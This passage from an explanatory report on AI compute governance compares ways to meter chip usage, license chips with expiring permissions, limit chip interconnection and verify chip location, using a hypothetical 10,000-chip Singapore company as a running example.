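Baker and colleagues' list of challenges shows how much work remains for both routes and for the outside checks:

| Challenge | What it involves | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Matching chips to designs | Comparing a scan of a finished chip with the code for its circuits | Any device that both sides must trust |
| Open security features | Developing well-vetted, open-source circuits for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection | Future AI chips |
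| Adoption | Getting those circuits into leading AI chips | Future AI chips |
| Network taps | Designing and making suitable taps, or finding existing ones that work | Outside checks and some forms of flexHEG |
| Physical sensors | Designing and making suitable sensors, or finding existing ones that work | Outside checks |
| Tamper-proof enclosures | Designing and making enclosures for servers | Outside checks and flexHEG |

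The second and third items make the two routes less distinct. If chipmakers adopted open, well-tested security circuits, commercial attestation would gain some of the properties that flexHEG's designers want. This would not help with the millions of AI chips already in use, so for those a government would have to rely on enclosures, taps and sensors that engineers can add, or accept the weaknesses of the existing features.

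Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes and organised attempts to break each proposal. They suggest that companies or intelligence agencies could make these attempts, or that NIST could run a contest. NIST has chosen widely used encryption standards through open competitions in which cryptographers spent years attacking one another's designs before anyone had to depend on them.

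## Measuring chip usage with existing counters or with a dedicated meter

The foreign government could not learn from an attestation report how much computing the Singapore company's chips had done. The chips contain performance counters, which engineers use to find out why a program runs slowly. A regulator could try to use those counters, or ask chipmakers to build a protected meter.

### What current chips count

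According to Ansari's summary of a 2024 RAND analysis, Nvidia's H100 could already measure floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic to other GPUs and the rest of the server, and power consumption. RAND suggested adapting these counters for governance by adding logic that would cap them at a limit set in a licence.

Researchers in 2026 have mostly used simpler readings. Nvidia's management software reports nine of them on every GPU since the Pascal generation: power draw, temperature, memory in use, two clock speeds, how busy the GPU and its memory are, and the data passing to and from the rest of the server. Rahman and Tajdari collected all nine once a second without measurably slowing the GPU (*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, 2026).

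None of the nine readings counts operations. A GPU can be busy the whole time and still do little arithmetic, for instance because it is waiting for data, so a regulator could only estimate FLOP from these readings. Nvidia's data-centre monitoring tool also reports the activity of the matrix-multiplication units and the traffic between GPUs, which should improve the estimate.

Exact counts are available, but collecting them with Nvidia's usual debugging tool is slow. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that used this tool to read 24 detailed counters, which made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. That slowdown might be acceptable for a few minutes of debugging, but it is impractical for a three-month training job.

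The bigger problem is that the owner's software reads the counters and reports the results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an owner could make up the readings, or record them during permitted work and replay them while the chip did something else. Ansari considers existing counters the cheapest way to meter a chip but the weakest against a dishonest owner.

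### What would make a reading trustworthy

Rahman and Tajdari set out three conditions for relying on the counters. Protected hardware or firmware has to read them directly, so that the owner's software cannot change the numbers. The chip has to sign each reading together with a fresh random number, so that an old reading cannot be passed off as a new one. Secure boot has to check the monitoring program, or the owner could replace it with one that approved everything.

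Nvidia's GPUs already have signing keys and secure boot, but they lack a protected path from the usage counters to the signature. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported in November that neither tamper-resistant ways of reading the counters nor attested firmware to monitor them existed yet.

A signed total would also need protection against resets. Suppose a chip signed its running total every hour, but the total went back to zero whenever the chip restarted. The owner could restart the chip just before each report, and every report would show a small number with a valid signature. To prevent this, the chip could store the total in memory that keeps its contents without power and only allows the number to increase.

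The record must have no gaps either. If all 10,000 chips stopped reporting for one day, they could have performed 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, running at a full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each. That is close to the strict treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A government might therefore count an unexplained gap as computation at full speed, which would give the owner a reason to keep the chips reporting.

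Nvidia's full confidential computing mode is another obstacle because it turns off the counters to protect customers. But a signed hourly total would reveal much less than a reading every second. New firmware could perhaps keep the counters running inside the chip and release only the total, though Nvidia would have to write and sign the firmware.

### A meter built into the chip

The most detailed design for a dedicated meter comes from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, by James Petrie, one of flexHEG's designers. The design's small security blocks are mainly meant to stop unauthorised use, but each also keeps a count.

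The count is an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence raises it by a set amount, and each operation the block lets through lowers it by one. While the allowance is zero, the block stops the part of the chip it controls, which could be a circuit that adds numbers or a junction that sends packets of data left or right.

The circuit that checks the licence's signature makes up most of a block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or some 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The random number generator adds fewer than 100 gates, and the counting logic is simple, so the whole block stays under 40,000 transistors. At that size, 10,000 blocks would use under 400 million transistors, or at most about 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

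Unusually for a meter, this arrangement does not require the verifier to trust any reading from the chip. The verifier knows how much allowance it has issued, and if the blocks work, the chip cannot have done more than that. The chip doesn't need a secret key to sign reports, so there is no such key for the owner to extract. However, the allowance gives only an upper limit on usage, so the verifier cannot tell whether an owner who bought a large allowance used it all or left the chip idle.

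The design also does not produce a FLOP total for the whole chip. A block on an adding circuit counts additions there, and a block at a junction counts packets. Engineers could run known jobs and record how quickly each allowance fell, but the number of FLOP per packet would vary between programs. A regulator that wanted a limit in FLOP would do better with blocks on the matrix-multiplication units, which do most of the arithmetic in AI training.

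An owner might try to rewrite a program so that it used only circuits without a block. To prevent this, the design has auditors check the chip's layout to make sure that every path passes through several blocks. Having many blocks would also make tampering easier to notice if the chip reported their counts. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) recommends several meters on each chip because altering one would create a mismatch with the others.

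So far, this meter is only a proposal. Ansari classifies on-chip metering as still needing research and development, and cites a finding that no working prototypes exist.

### Counting with a guarantee processor

FlexHEG's guarantee processor would combine the usage counts of all the chips that contributed to a model, but it would first need a count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading this from the performance counters, working it out from the instructions the chip receives, or estimating it from power use. The guarantee processor can protect the count after receiving it, but a false reading from the AI chip would still make the total wrong.

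The guarantee processor's main advantage over a simple meter is that it can connect computation to a particular model. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre to serve models and 20% for training, when it is using the whole site for one large training run. Each chip's total computation could be the same in both cases. The guarantee processors' log for the finished model would show that the developer had used every chip to train it.

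A chip could have both a protected meter and a guarantee processor. The meter, placed on the matrix-multiplication units, would give the guarantee processor a local count that was harder to falsify, and the guarantee processor would work out which model the count belonged to. Ansari instead recommends existing counters for domestic rules where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for uses that need stronger assurance.

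### What 10,000 chips add up to

To see what a meter might report, suppose the Singapore company uses all its chips for one training run. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second, but training software often achieves only part of that, so assume 4 × 10^14. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds. The total is

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 after 29 days. To reach 10^26 in 90 days, the company would need about 32,000 chips.

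These figures depend on what counts as an operation. AI chips can store numbers in formats of different sizes, and smaller formats are less precise but faster. Kimpson and colleagues list top speeds for Nvidia's A100 ranging from 19.5 trillion operations per second with 32-bit numbers on its general-purpose units to 624 trillion with 8-bit integers on its matrix units. A chip's hourly operation count might therefore be 32 times as high without the chip doing 32 times as much useful work.

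Newer chips can also train models with 8-bit floating-point numbers, usually at about twice the speed of 16-bit ones. Vladimir Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). A rule has to specify whether 8-bit and 16-bit operations count equally, and whether integer operations count at all. The 2023 US reporting rule, since revoked, covered both integer and floating-point operations, so a meter that ignored integer operations could have missed work that the rule covered.

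Sparsity makes the operation count ambiguous too. If half of a model's weights are zero in a suitable pattern, recent Nvidia chips can skip the multiplications by those zeros. Nvidia's advertised speeds sometimes include the skipped operations, which doubles the figure. A meter would presumably count only the operations the chip performed, whereas a developer might calculate the total from the model's size and include the skipped ones.

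A meter can also count more computation than the standard formula gives. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. Training normally takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass. If the forward pass counts as one unit, repeating all of it raises the total from about three units to four. A meter would count all four, but a developer using the standard formula would report three.

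The table shows how each change would alter the 90-day total for the 10,000 chips.

| Change to the example | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
| None | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| The chips are idle for a fifth of the time | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Better software reaches 6 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| The run uses 8-bit numbers at twice the speed | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| The run uses 8-bit numbers at 4.4 times the speed | 1.4 × 10^26 |
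| The total includes an equal number of skipped operations | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| The total excludes a repeated forward pass | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| The company leaves out 1,000 chips | 2.8 × 10^25 |

The highest total is about six times the lowest, and most of the difference comes from counting rules and engineering choices. Leaving out 1,000 chips changes the total much less, but those chips could perform 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the strict treaty threshold. Small errors also matter near a limit. A company with 33,000 chips would perform 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days and could report a total below 10^26 by hiding 3% of it.

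### Telling what a chip is doing

Until trustworthy meters exist, a government might try to infer a chip's work from other signs. Several experiments have tested this, and the results were much better for the type of work than for the amount.

Rahman and Tajdari used the nine standard readings to tell training from other workloads. They ran 162 different workloads on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and collected about 117 hours of readings. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, was 98.2% accurate, and more than 99% accurate on GPU models it had not seen. Accuracy fell when they disguised the training, to as low as 43% for disguises the classifier had not seen.

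The classifier mislabeled other work as training about 3% of the time. If the Singapore company used all 10,000 chips to serve models, a single check might wrongly flag about 300. A government could repeat the check over several hours before acting, but the classifier might keep mislabeling an unusual but permitted program.

These results assume that the readings are genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that assumption by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. The probe took 10 million readings per second for five seconds at a time, while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen.

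The clearest sign of training was a brief drop in current when the software updated the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the arithmetic units do less work. Serving a model doesn't involve this step. Some disguises made training harder to detect, but all of them slowed it by 28% to 69%. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU, and an inspector would have to install and guard a probe for each chip.

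### Why power cannot replace a count

An electricity meter alone can't determine a chip's FLOP total, because the same amount of energy could power a few operations of one kind or many of another. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation on the A100 varied about 25-fold. Operations on 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least, at 0.79 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Operations on 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch as much as possible used the most, at 19.5 picojoules each.

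Researchers have calculated how much computation an owner could hide from a verifier who has a perfect power meter and knows that the declared job ran in 16-bit numbers. The owner can run the declared job with less energy than the verifier expects and use the energy saved for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared job leaves free.

Let *h* be the share of the chip's 16-bit capacity that the declared job uses. For hidden work in 8-bit integers, the spare energy allows up to 2.14*h* + 0.26 of that capacity, where 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the chip's background power use. The spare time allows up to 2(1 − *h*), because the A100 handles 8-bit integers twice as fast. A larger declared job leaves more spare energy but less spare time, so the most hidden work is possible where the two limits meet, at *h* = 0.42. There it could reach 1.16 times the chip's full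 16-bit capacity.

That worst case is generous to the owner because it assumes that every uncertainty works in the owner's favour at once and that hidden work uses only as much energy as multiplying zeros, which is useless. But when Kimpson and colleagues ran an honest job and a dishonest one that used the same total energy, the dishonest job still hid the use of 41% of the chip's capacity.

A verifier with more information could lower this limit. If it re-ran the declared job on its own chips and knew the clock speed of the owner's chips, the limit would fall from 1.16 to 0.34. If it could also assume that the hidden work resembled a real language model, the limit would fall to 0.071, and better knowledge of the background power would lower it to 0.059. However, no verifier yet has a reliable way to observe the clock speed, and without knowing that speed, re-running the job leaves the limit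 at about 1.

Suppose the Singapore company had 10,000 A100s and these results applied to all of them. Over 90 days, 0.41 of their capacity would be about 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. Even 0.059 would be 1.4 × 10^24, above the strict treaty threshold. The calculation is rough because Kimpson and colleagues studied single GPUs and have not extended their method to a whole data centre. Still, it suggests a power meter would be more useful as a check on a chip's own count than as a substitute for it.

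### What a perfect total would tell a regulator

Even if engineers solved all these problems and every chip reported an exact, untampered count, regulators would still have to decide what the count implied about the AI models. That became harder on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used under 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

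A perfect meter set to flag training runs above 10^26 FLOPs would not have flagged those models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models and that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

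The disclosure started an argument on LessWrong about treaties that rely on measuring computation. The user backslashN thought it was very bad news for such treaties, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov was less worried, because the word "most" means Anthropic's strongest models could have used more than 10^26, and a treaty might still work if the most dangerous capabilities needed that much. Nesov also treated the number format behind Anthropic's figure as unknown, which makes even this total hard to compare with another company's.

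Any fixed threshold will probably weaken with time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a common scale and estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two.

Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would have to monitor smaller groups of chips. At the speed in the example, about 3,200 chips could perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and 320 could perform 10^24. A lower threshold would also cover more models. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Many of them might pose little risk.

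This is less of a problem if the total only decides which models deserve a closer look. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds this way, to trigger notifications, tests and risk assessments. Regulators would then use the results of those, rather than the FLOP total, to help decide what the developer had to do. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that proving a model stayed under a limit does not show that the limit was a good one.

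A data centre's total also doesn't show how the company divided its computing between training, experiments and serving customers. Anthropic now voluntarily publishes some information of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A regulator could ask other companies for the same breakdown and check that the parts add up to the signed totals.

Such a check may be the best use for an exact count, because it doesn't depend on any link between FLOP and capability. If the Singapore company's chips reported 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its declared jobs came to 2.9 × 10^25, the government could ask about the difference of 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The company and the government would first have to agree on how to count repeated and skipped operations, since either kind could easily explain a gap of that size.

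## Whether a chip should report its use or refuse to run

If the Singapore company's totals did not add up, the foreign government could fine it, stop its supply of new chips or press for an inspection. The chips would keep working in the meantime. Several proposals would instead have the hardware limit how long a chip can run, how many chips can work together, or which jobs a chip will accept.

### Licences that run out

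A government cannot rely on sending a chip a signal to stop, because the chip's owner could block it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. A 2024 RAND report led by Gabriel Kulp proposed this approach, calling it offline licensing. The chip needs no connection to the licence's issuer, because the owner can collect the licence and load it onto the chip.

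*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter, and a mechanism that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. According to Ansari, an unlicensed GPU in RAND's version drops to 1% of its normal performance.

In the scheme described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator returns a small signed file that names the chip, carries a serial number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. Clock cycles are easier to count than operations, and counting them is enough if the aim is only to switch a chip on or off.

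When the chip starts, it checks that the licence has the regulator's signature, the chip's own identity number, and a higher serial number than any licence the chip has already used. It then records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work. Each clock cycle lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

The paper's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under eight days, so the Singapore company would need about 1,300 licences a day for its 10,000 chips. Software could handle most of the requests.

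The chip also needs a record of used licences that its owner cannot erase. It could blow a one-way fuse for each licence, but existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. Over a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days on average with 100 fuses, or 37 days with 50. The chip loses any unused allowance when it powers off, so a crash could waste a licence. Alternatively, the chip could generate a random number at each start and accept only a licence containing that number, as Petrie's security blocks would. The owner would then need a new licence after every restart.

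Attestation could help prevent owners from stockpiling licences. An owner who expected a dispute might save them up, so before issuing more licences, the regulator could demand a signed report that the chip had used its old ones.

### Who issues the licences

The same paper argues that a regulator should decide who gets a licence, though the chipmaker's servers could still deliver the licences, because a chipmaker might approve too many to avoid the bad publicity of refusing customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a central authority that would renew or refuse licences based on the current level of risk, which would let it pause AI development.

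The chips could also stop without the authority intending it. If someone destroyed all its signing keys, every chip would stop permanently once its licences ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. It also suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or bring in new licences on a storage device. Someone who stole the keys could license any chip, though using different keys for different batches would limit how many chips each stolen key could license.

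The authority might also abuse its power, and fear of a kill switch could put off foreign buyers. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so that they could shut down a chip only if they all agreed. With five states, four could stop issuing licences and the chips would still work. But any one of the five could license chips that smugglers had brought to it, and a thief would need only one state's key. If four of the five had to sign, smuggling and theft would be harder to cover up, but any two states could stop a chip by refusing.

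Baker and colleagues describe a version that gives the verifier information but no veto. The owner would set aside a few chips to approve its own licence requests, and the verifier would monitor all communication with them. The Singapore company could license any chip it liked, but the foreign government would know about every licence. The company would also need backup approval chips in secure storage in case someone sabotaged the first ones.

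Another safeguard is to let unlicensed chips fall back on a minimal set of rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that these rules could allow small clusters and particular models that the authorities have approved as safe. Most chips that serve models to users might then never need a licence. However, the approvals would be permanent, and people may not discover how dangerous a model is until long after its release.

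### Limits on linking chips

Another way to prevent large training runs is to limit the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest. RAND proposes doing this with fixed sets, groups of chips that can exchange data at full speed only with one another. Ansari describes a suggested limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group, compared with the 900 gigabytes per second that an H100 can exchange with neighbouring GPUs.

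Suppose the Singapore company had to keep its chips in groups of 128. At 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, one group would take about 226 days to reach the strict treaty threshold of 10^24 FLOP, while all 10,000 chips working together would take less than three days.

With a fixed set of chips, the manufacturer gives permission once, when it assembles the set. Nobody can later withdraw that permission, and the set keeps working if the manufacturer goes out of business. The drawback is that broken chips can't be replaced, because the set rejects all new chips. O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem.

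They also describe an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect to each other. Each chip would check the identity of the others before exchanging data, and a regulator could raise or lower the cap. This would suit a company whose needs change, but the regulator could also cripple a cluster by lowering its cap. If the regulator disappeared, the chips could keep their last cap, but the company could never expand the cluster.

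Networking limits may also be easier to get around than licences. An owner may need to compromise only a few chips to pass training updates between separate groups, rather than defeat a licence check on every chip.

New training methods that need less communication add to the problem. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) across continents at ordinary internet speeds. For a model with a trillion parameters, a full update would be 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it would take 33 minutes if a group of chips were limited to 1 gigabyte per second in total, but only 16 seconds if that limit applied to each chip and 128 chips shared the work. According to *Beyond Training*, these training methods can also make the activity at each site look like ordinary non-AI work.

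Ansari rates chip-level networking limits as speculative. Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without also blocking other large computing jobs.

### Chips that refuse particular jobs

FlexHEG could also enforce rules about the work itself. The guarantee processor could block the combining of two partly trained results if that would take a model over a limit. It could also block the transfer of finished weights to a chip without flexHEG.

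Baker and colleagues describe a simpler option that combines their signed job certificates with licensing. The verifier would renew a chip's licence only after checking its certificates. Chips in a secret data centre would soon stop working, because their owner could not submit the certificates without revealing the chips.

Fully automatic rules are harder to write. Some AI models, called mixtures of experts, combine several networks that each handle certain inputs. A developer could train five such networks separately with 9 × 10^24 FLOP each, keeping each one under a limit of 10^25 FLOP while using 4.5 × 10^25 in total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* predicts that dividing a system this way would make it less capable. It suggests that regulators ask for basic information about training runs and check for many similar runs happening at once, so even automatic enforcement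 would need some reporting.

Permission here comes from whoever signs the rules. If the signatories stopped renewing them, the chips would either shut down or fall back on the minimal rules. Aarne and Petrie worry about a different abuse, in which a state might secretly find a way around the rules and then refuse to sign the update that would close the loophole, while every other state remained bound by the rules.

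Owners could avoid outside rule-makers by locking their own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, with no way to cancel. The chips would give others proof of the commitment. Two rivals could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so neither would have to risk its whole stock first.

### Withholding the key to a model

Today's commercial confidential computing can control who gets a secret, though it enforces none of these limits. A developer can put an encrypted model on a rented machine and keep the decryption key on its own key server. When the machine starts, its TEE creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in its attestation. If the reports from the CPU and the GPU pass the usual checks, the key server sends the model's key, encrypted so that only that TEE can read it.

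The developer would normally run the key server, though a government could require a say in whether it releases the key. If the server disappeared, models already running would continue, but they could not restart after a reboot without a backup of the key. An operator who abused control of the server could cut customers off from the model but not from their chips. Stopping a model that is already running requires the software in the TEE to request permission repeatedly, as it did in Mithril Security's demonstration.

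Suppose an American developer rents 2,000 of the Singapore company's 10,000 chips to serve its model. The foreign government insists that the key server release the key only to machines whose approved software logs the model's use. If the company changes that software, the model won't start.

The other 8,000 chips need no key. The company could use them to train its own model past 10^24 FLOP in less than four days and past 10^25 in 36 days, and the key server would have no record of it. The company could also end the lease, turn off confidential computing and add the remaining 2,000 chips to the run.

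With offline licensing, the government could refuse to renew the licences for all 10,000 chips, whatever they were running, or only for some, such as 1,000 chips that inspectors found had left the building. Together, those 1,000 chips could perform 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day. If each had just started an eight-day licence, they could perform about 2.7 × 10^23 more before they stopped. With 90-day licences, they could perform 3.1 × 10^24, three times the strict threshold of 10^24. To keep them below the threshold, each licence would have to last less than 29 days. A chip with only 50 spare fuses could not support licences that short unless it used the random-number method.

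The calculation starts on the day the inspectors noticed the chips were missing. Until then, the company could keep requesting licences for the chips and passing those licences on to whoever had them, since a licence specifies a chip but not its location. If the company had lost the chips by accident, refusing their licences would at least reassure other governments that nobody could use the chips for long.

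A firmware update could add offline licensing to existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* finds that Nvidia's documents suggest the H100 already has the necessary protections. The repurposed route could then control the whole chip, though a skilled attacker with physical access might still get around the firmware.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has restricted how customers use its chips before. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. That February, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved the card's mining speed. The driver scanned for signs of Ethereum's mining algorithm, and checks between the driver, firmware and chip were meant to stop users from removing the limit. Nvidia also announced its CMP cards for miners, so the limiter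 helped it sell different products to the two groups.

Within a month, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that switched the limiter off on some machines. It put a revised limiter on more cards that May. Mining programs gradually regained full speed by May 2022, about 15 months after the first limiter appeared. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the limiter's purpose.

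Like the limiter, a chip that refused particular jobs would have to recognise a type of work. A licence check only has to count clock cycles, so *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* expects it to be simpler to build. But licensing is also vulnerable to mistakes like the accidental driver release. If a chipmaker signed one faulty version of the firmware, owners could keep using it on any chip that had not yet installed an update blocking older versions.

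Other commercial restrictions have lasted longer. Intel On Demand makes customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of Intel processors. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* cites the iPhone, whose hardware is meant to block apps from outside Apple's App Store. Baker and colleagues note that people often removed the iPhone's restrictions in the early to mid-2010s, but that publicly known methods now work only on phones that have not been updated for several years. A chip smuggler would avoid such updates, though most iPhone owners want them.

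### When penalties are enough

Penalties work best against an owner with a lot to lose. Belfield proposes regular usage reports and audits of large data centres, with sanctions for companies that break the rules and access to the newest chips only for those that comply. The Singapore company has customers to keep and will want the next generation of chips, so the threat of being blacklisted might be enough. Mistakes in reporting would also do less harm, because a faulty report would lead to questions, while a faulty licence system could shut down 10,000 chips.

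Agreements between rival states may be more stable if chips report their use than if they refuse to run. Aarne and Petrie argue that if one state broke an agreement based on reporting, the other could respond at once by abandoning it too. If the rules were built into the chips, a state that had secretly learned to remove the rules could gain a long lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

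In their rough model, Aarne and Petrie assume that a state values winning an AI race about 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power, and would have a 75% chance of winning if it cheated first. Even then, a 10% risk of the race ending in catastrophe could be enough to make the state comply. The argument for reporting would fail if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before anyone could react, but they do not find that plausible at present.

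Penalties do little against someone the government cannot find or punish. A smuggled chip sends no reports, and its new owner may be in a country that will not cooperate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) sees licences as useful against owners who obtained chips illegally or who refuse a legally required check. Licences would also make smuggling less profitable, since few people would pay full price for a chip that might stop working in a few weeks.

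However, this works only if the chip had the licence check before it was smuggled. Owners of chips already in China would have no reason to install a firmware update that adds the check. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* suggests requiring the update for warranty coverage or for easier approval of future purchases, but that would persuade only owners who deal openly with the manufacturer. For new chips, rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes enforcing export restrictions with offline licensing and fixed sets.

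Licences also restrict only chips whose designers build in a licence check. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. TSMC makes chips to its customers' designs, and Huawei would have had no reason to include a licence check.

For a known business like the Singapore company, the government could probably rely mostly on reporting backed by penalties. A licence would matter mainly for chips that left the company's data centre, and the government would still need a way to detect their removal. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using licences where the risks justify them, for example when exporting chips to countries where theft or illegal re-export is more likely.

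## Verifying where chips are

Existing chip features have come closer to wide use in verifying location than in any other governance task. A location check needs a chip that can prove its identity and a clock that the owner does not control. Nvidia's recent chips can already prove their identity, and the verifier can supply the clock. The check does not need a protected count of operations, which current chips lack.

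The location estimate can also be rough. If the foreign government mainly fears that the Singapore company's chips will end up in China, an error of 50 km hardly matters, because even the Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore.

### How a timed reply limits the distance

The leading method, delay-based location verification, uses servers called landmarks at known places. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a plan to put landmarks in data centres around the world.

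Suppose the foreign government has a landmark in Singapore. The landmark records the time and sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its attestation key and sends it back. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature. Because the number was random, nobody could have prepared the reply in advance.

If the round trip takes time *t* and the signal travels at speed *v*, the chip can be no more than *vt*/2 from the landmark. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km. The true distance is probably much shorter, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign.

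A cautious verifier would assume a signal faster than fibre, because the owner might have a radio link. Radio signals in air travel almost as fast as light in empty space, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the same 4 milliseconds would allow a distance of 600 km. *AI compute governance*, a forum post that builds on a proposal from CNAS, uses the higher speed to set a deadline for the reply and the lower fibre speed to work out how close the landmark has to be.

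In the Singapore company's case, light would need at least 13.3 milliseconds to reach Hainan and return. If the government accepted only replies that took less than 13 milliseconds, no chip in Hainan could reply in time, however good its connection. A chip that was where the company said it was could pass from up to 1,300 km away from the landmark if a perfectly straight fibre connected them. Real connections are slower, so the landmark would need to be closer than that.

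A second landmark can narrow the area. Suppose a landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, received a signed reply from one of the chips in 2 milliseconds. The chip would have to be within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur if the signal travelled by fibre, or within 300 km if it travelled at the speed of light, so it could not be in Singapore.

Network congestion is a limited problem because it can slow a reply but cannot speed it up. The landmark can query the chip many times and keep the fastest signed reply, so one quick reply is enough to place the chip, even after 50 slow ones.

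The time the chip takes to sign is a bigger problem. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, even a chip right beside the landmark takes at least that long to reply, which adds 1,000 km to the distance limit in fibre. The verifier could subtract those 10 milliseconds, but if the owner then found a way to make the chip sign in 4, the chip could be 600 km further away without the verifier noticing.

### What the owner can fake

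The owner can easily make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, so a slow reply to a landmark in Hong Kong is no evidence that the chip is outside China.

Making a chip seem closer is much harder, because the reply would have to travel faster than light. A virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise a user's location from websites, would not help because routing traffic through another server adds delay.

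This protection fails if something other than the chip can produce the signature. If the company copied a chip's attestation key to a small server in Singapore, the server could sign replies for the chip after smugglers took the chip to Shenzhen. A government with a list of the chips would demand a reply from each, so the company would need 1,000 keys to hide the removal of 1,000 chips, though one server could hold them all. Chuang and colleagues took their keys from CPUs, not from Nvidia's GPUs, so this attack may be harder than theirs, but each key would hide the removal of a chip worth perhaps $30,000.

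A careless design might let the owner cheat without stealing a key. Suppose the landmark timed replies from the server that houses the GPU, but collected the GPU's signature separately with no deadline. The owner could leave an ordinary server in Singapore to answer the timed messages and forward the signature requests to the GPU in Shenzhen. To prevent this, the GPU's signed reply must itself meet the deadline.

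A chip also cannot respond to the delay-based check while it is switched off. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher on export controls, told Tavenner in an interview that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that every sale is an opportunity for smuggling. The check would provide no evidence during those stages. The first sign of trouble might be that a chip never came online, but that could equally mean it was still in a warehouse.

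A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The Singapore company could keep all 10,000 chips in the right building, rent them over the internet to a customer in China, and still pass every location check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats a chip's location, user and use as three things to verify separately.

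### How the method compares with others

The most thorough assessment comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judges methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Of the five categories it considers, one is geolocation, which has three main types:

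| Method | How it locates a chip | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
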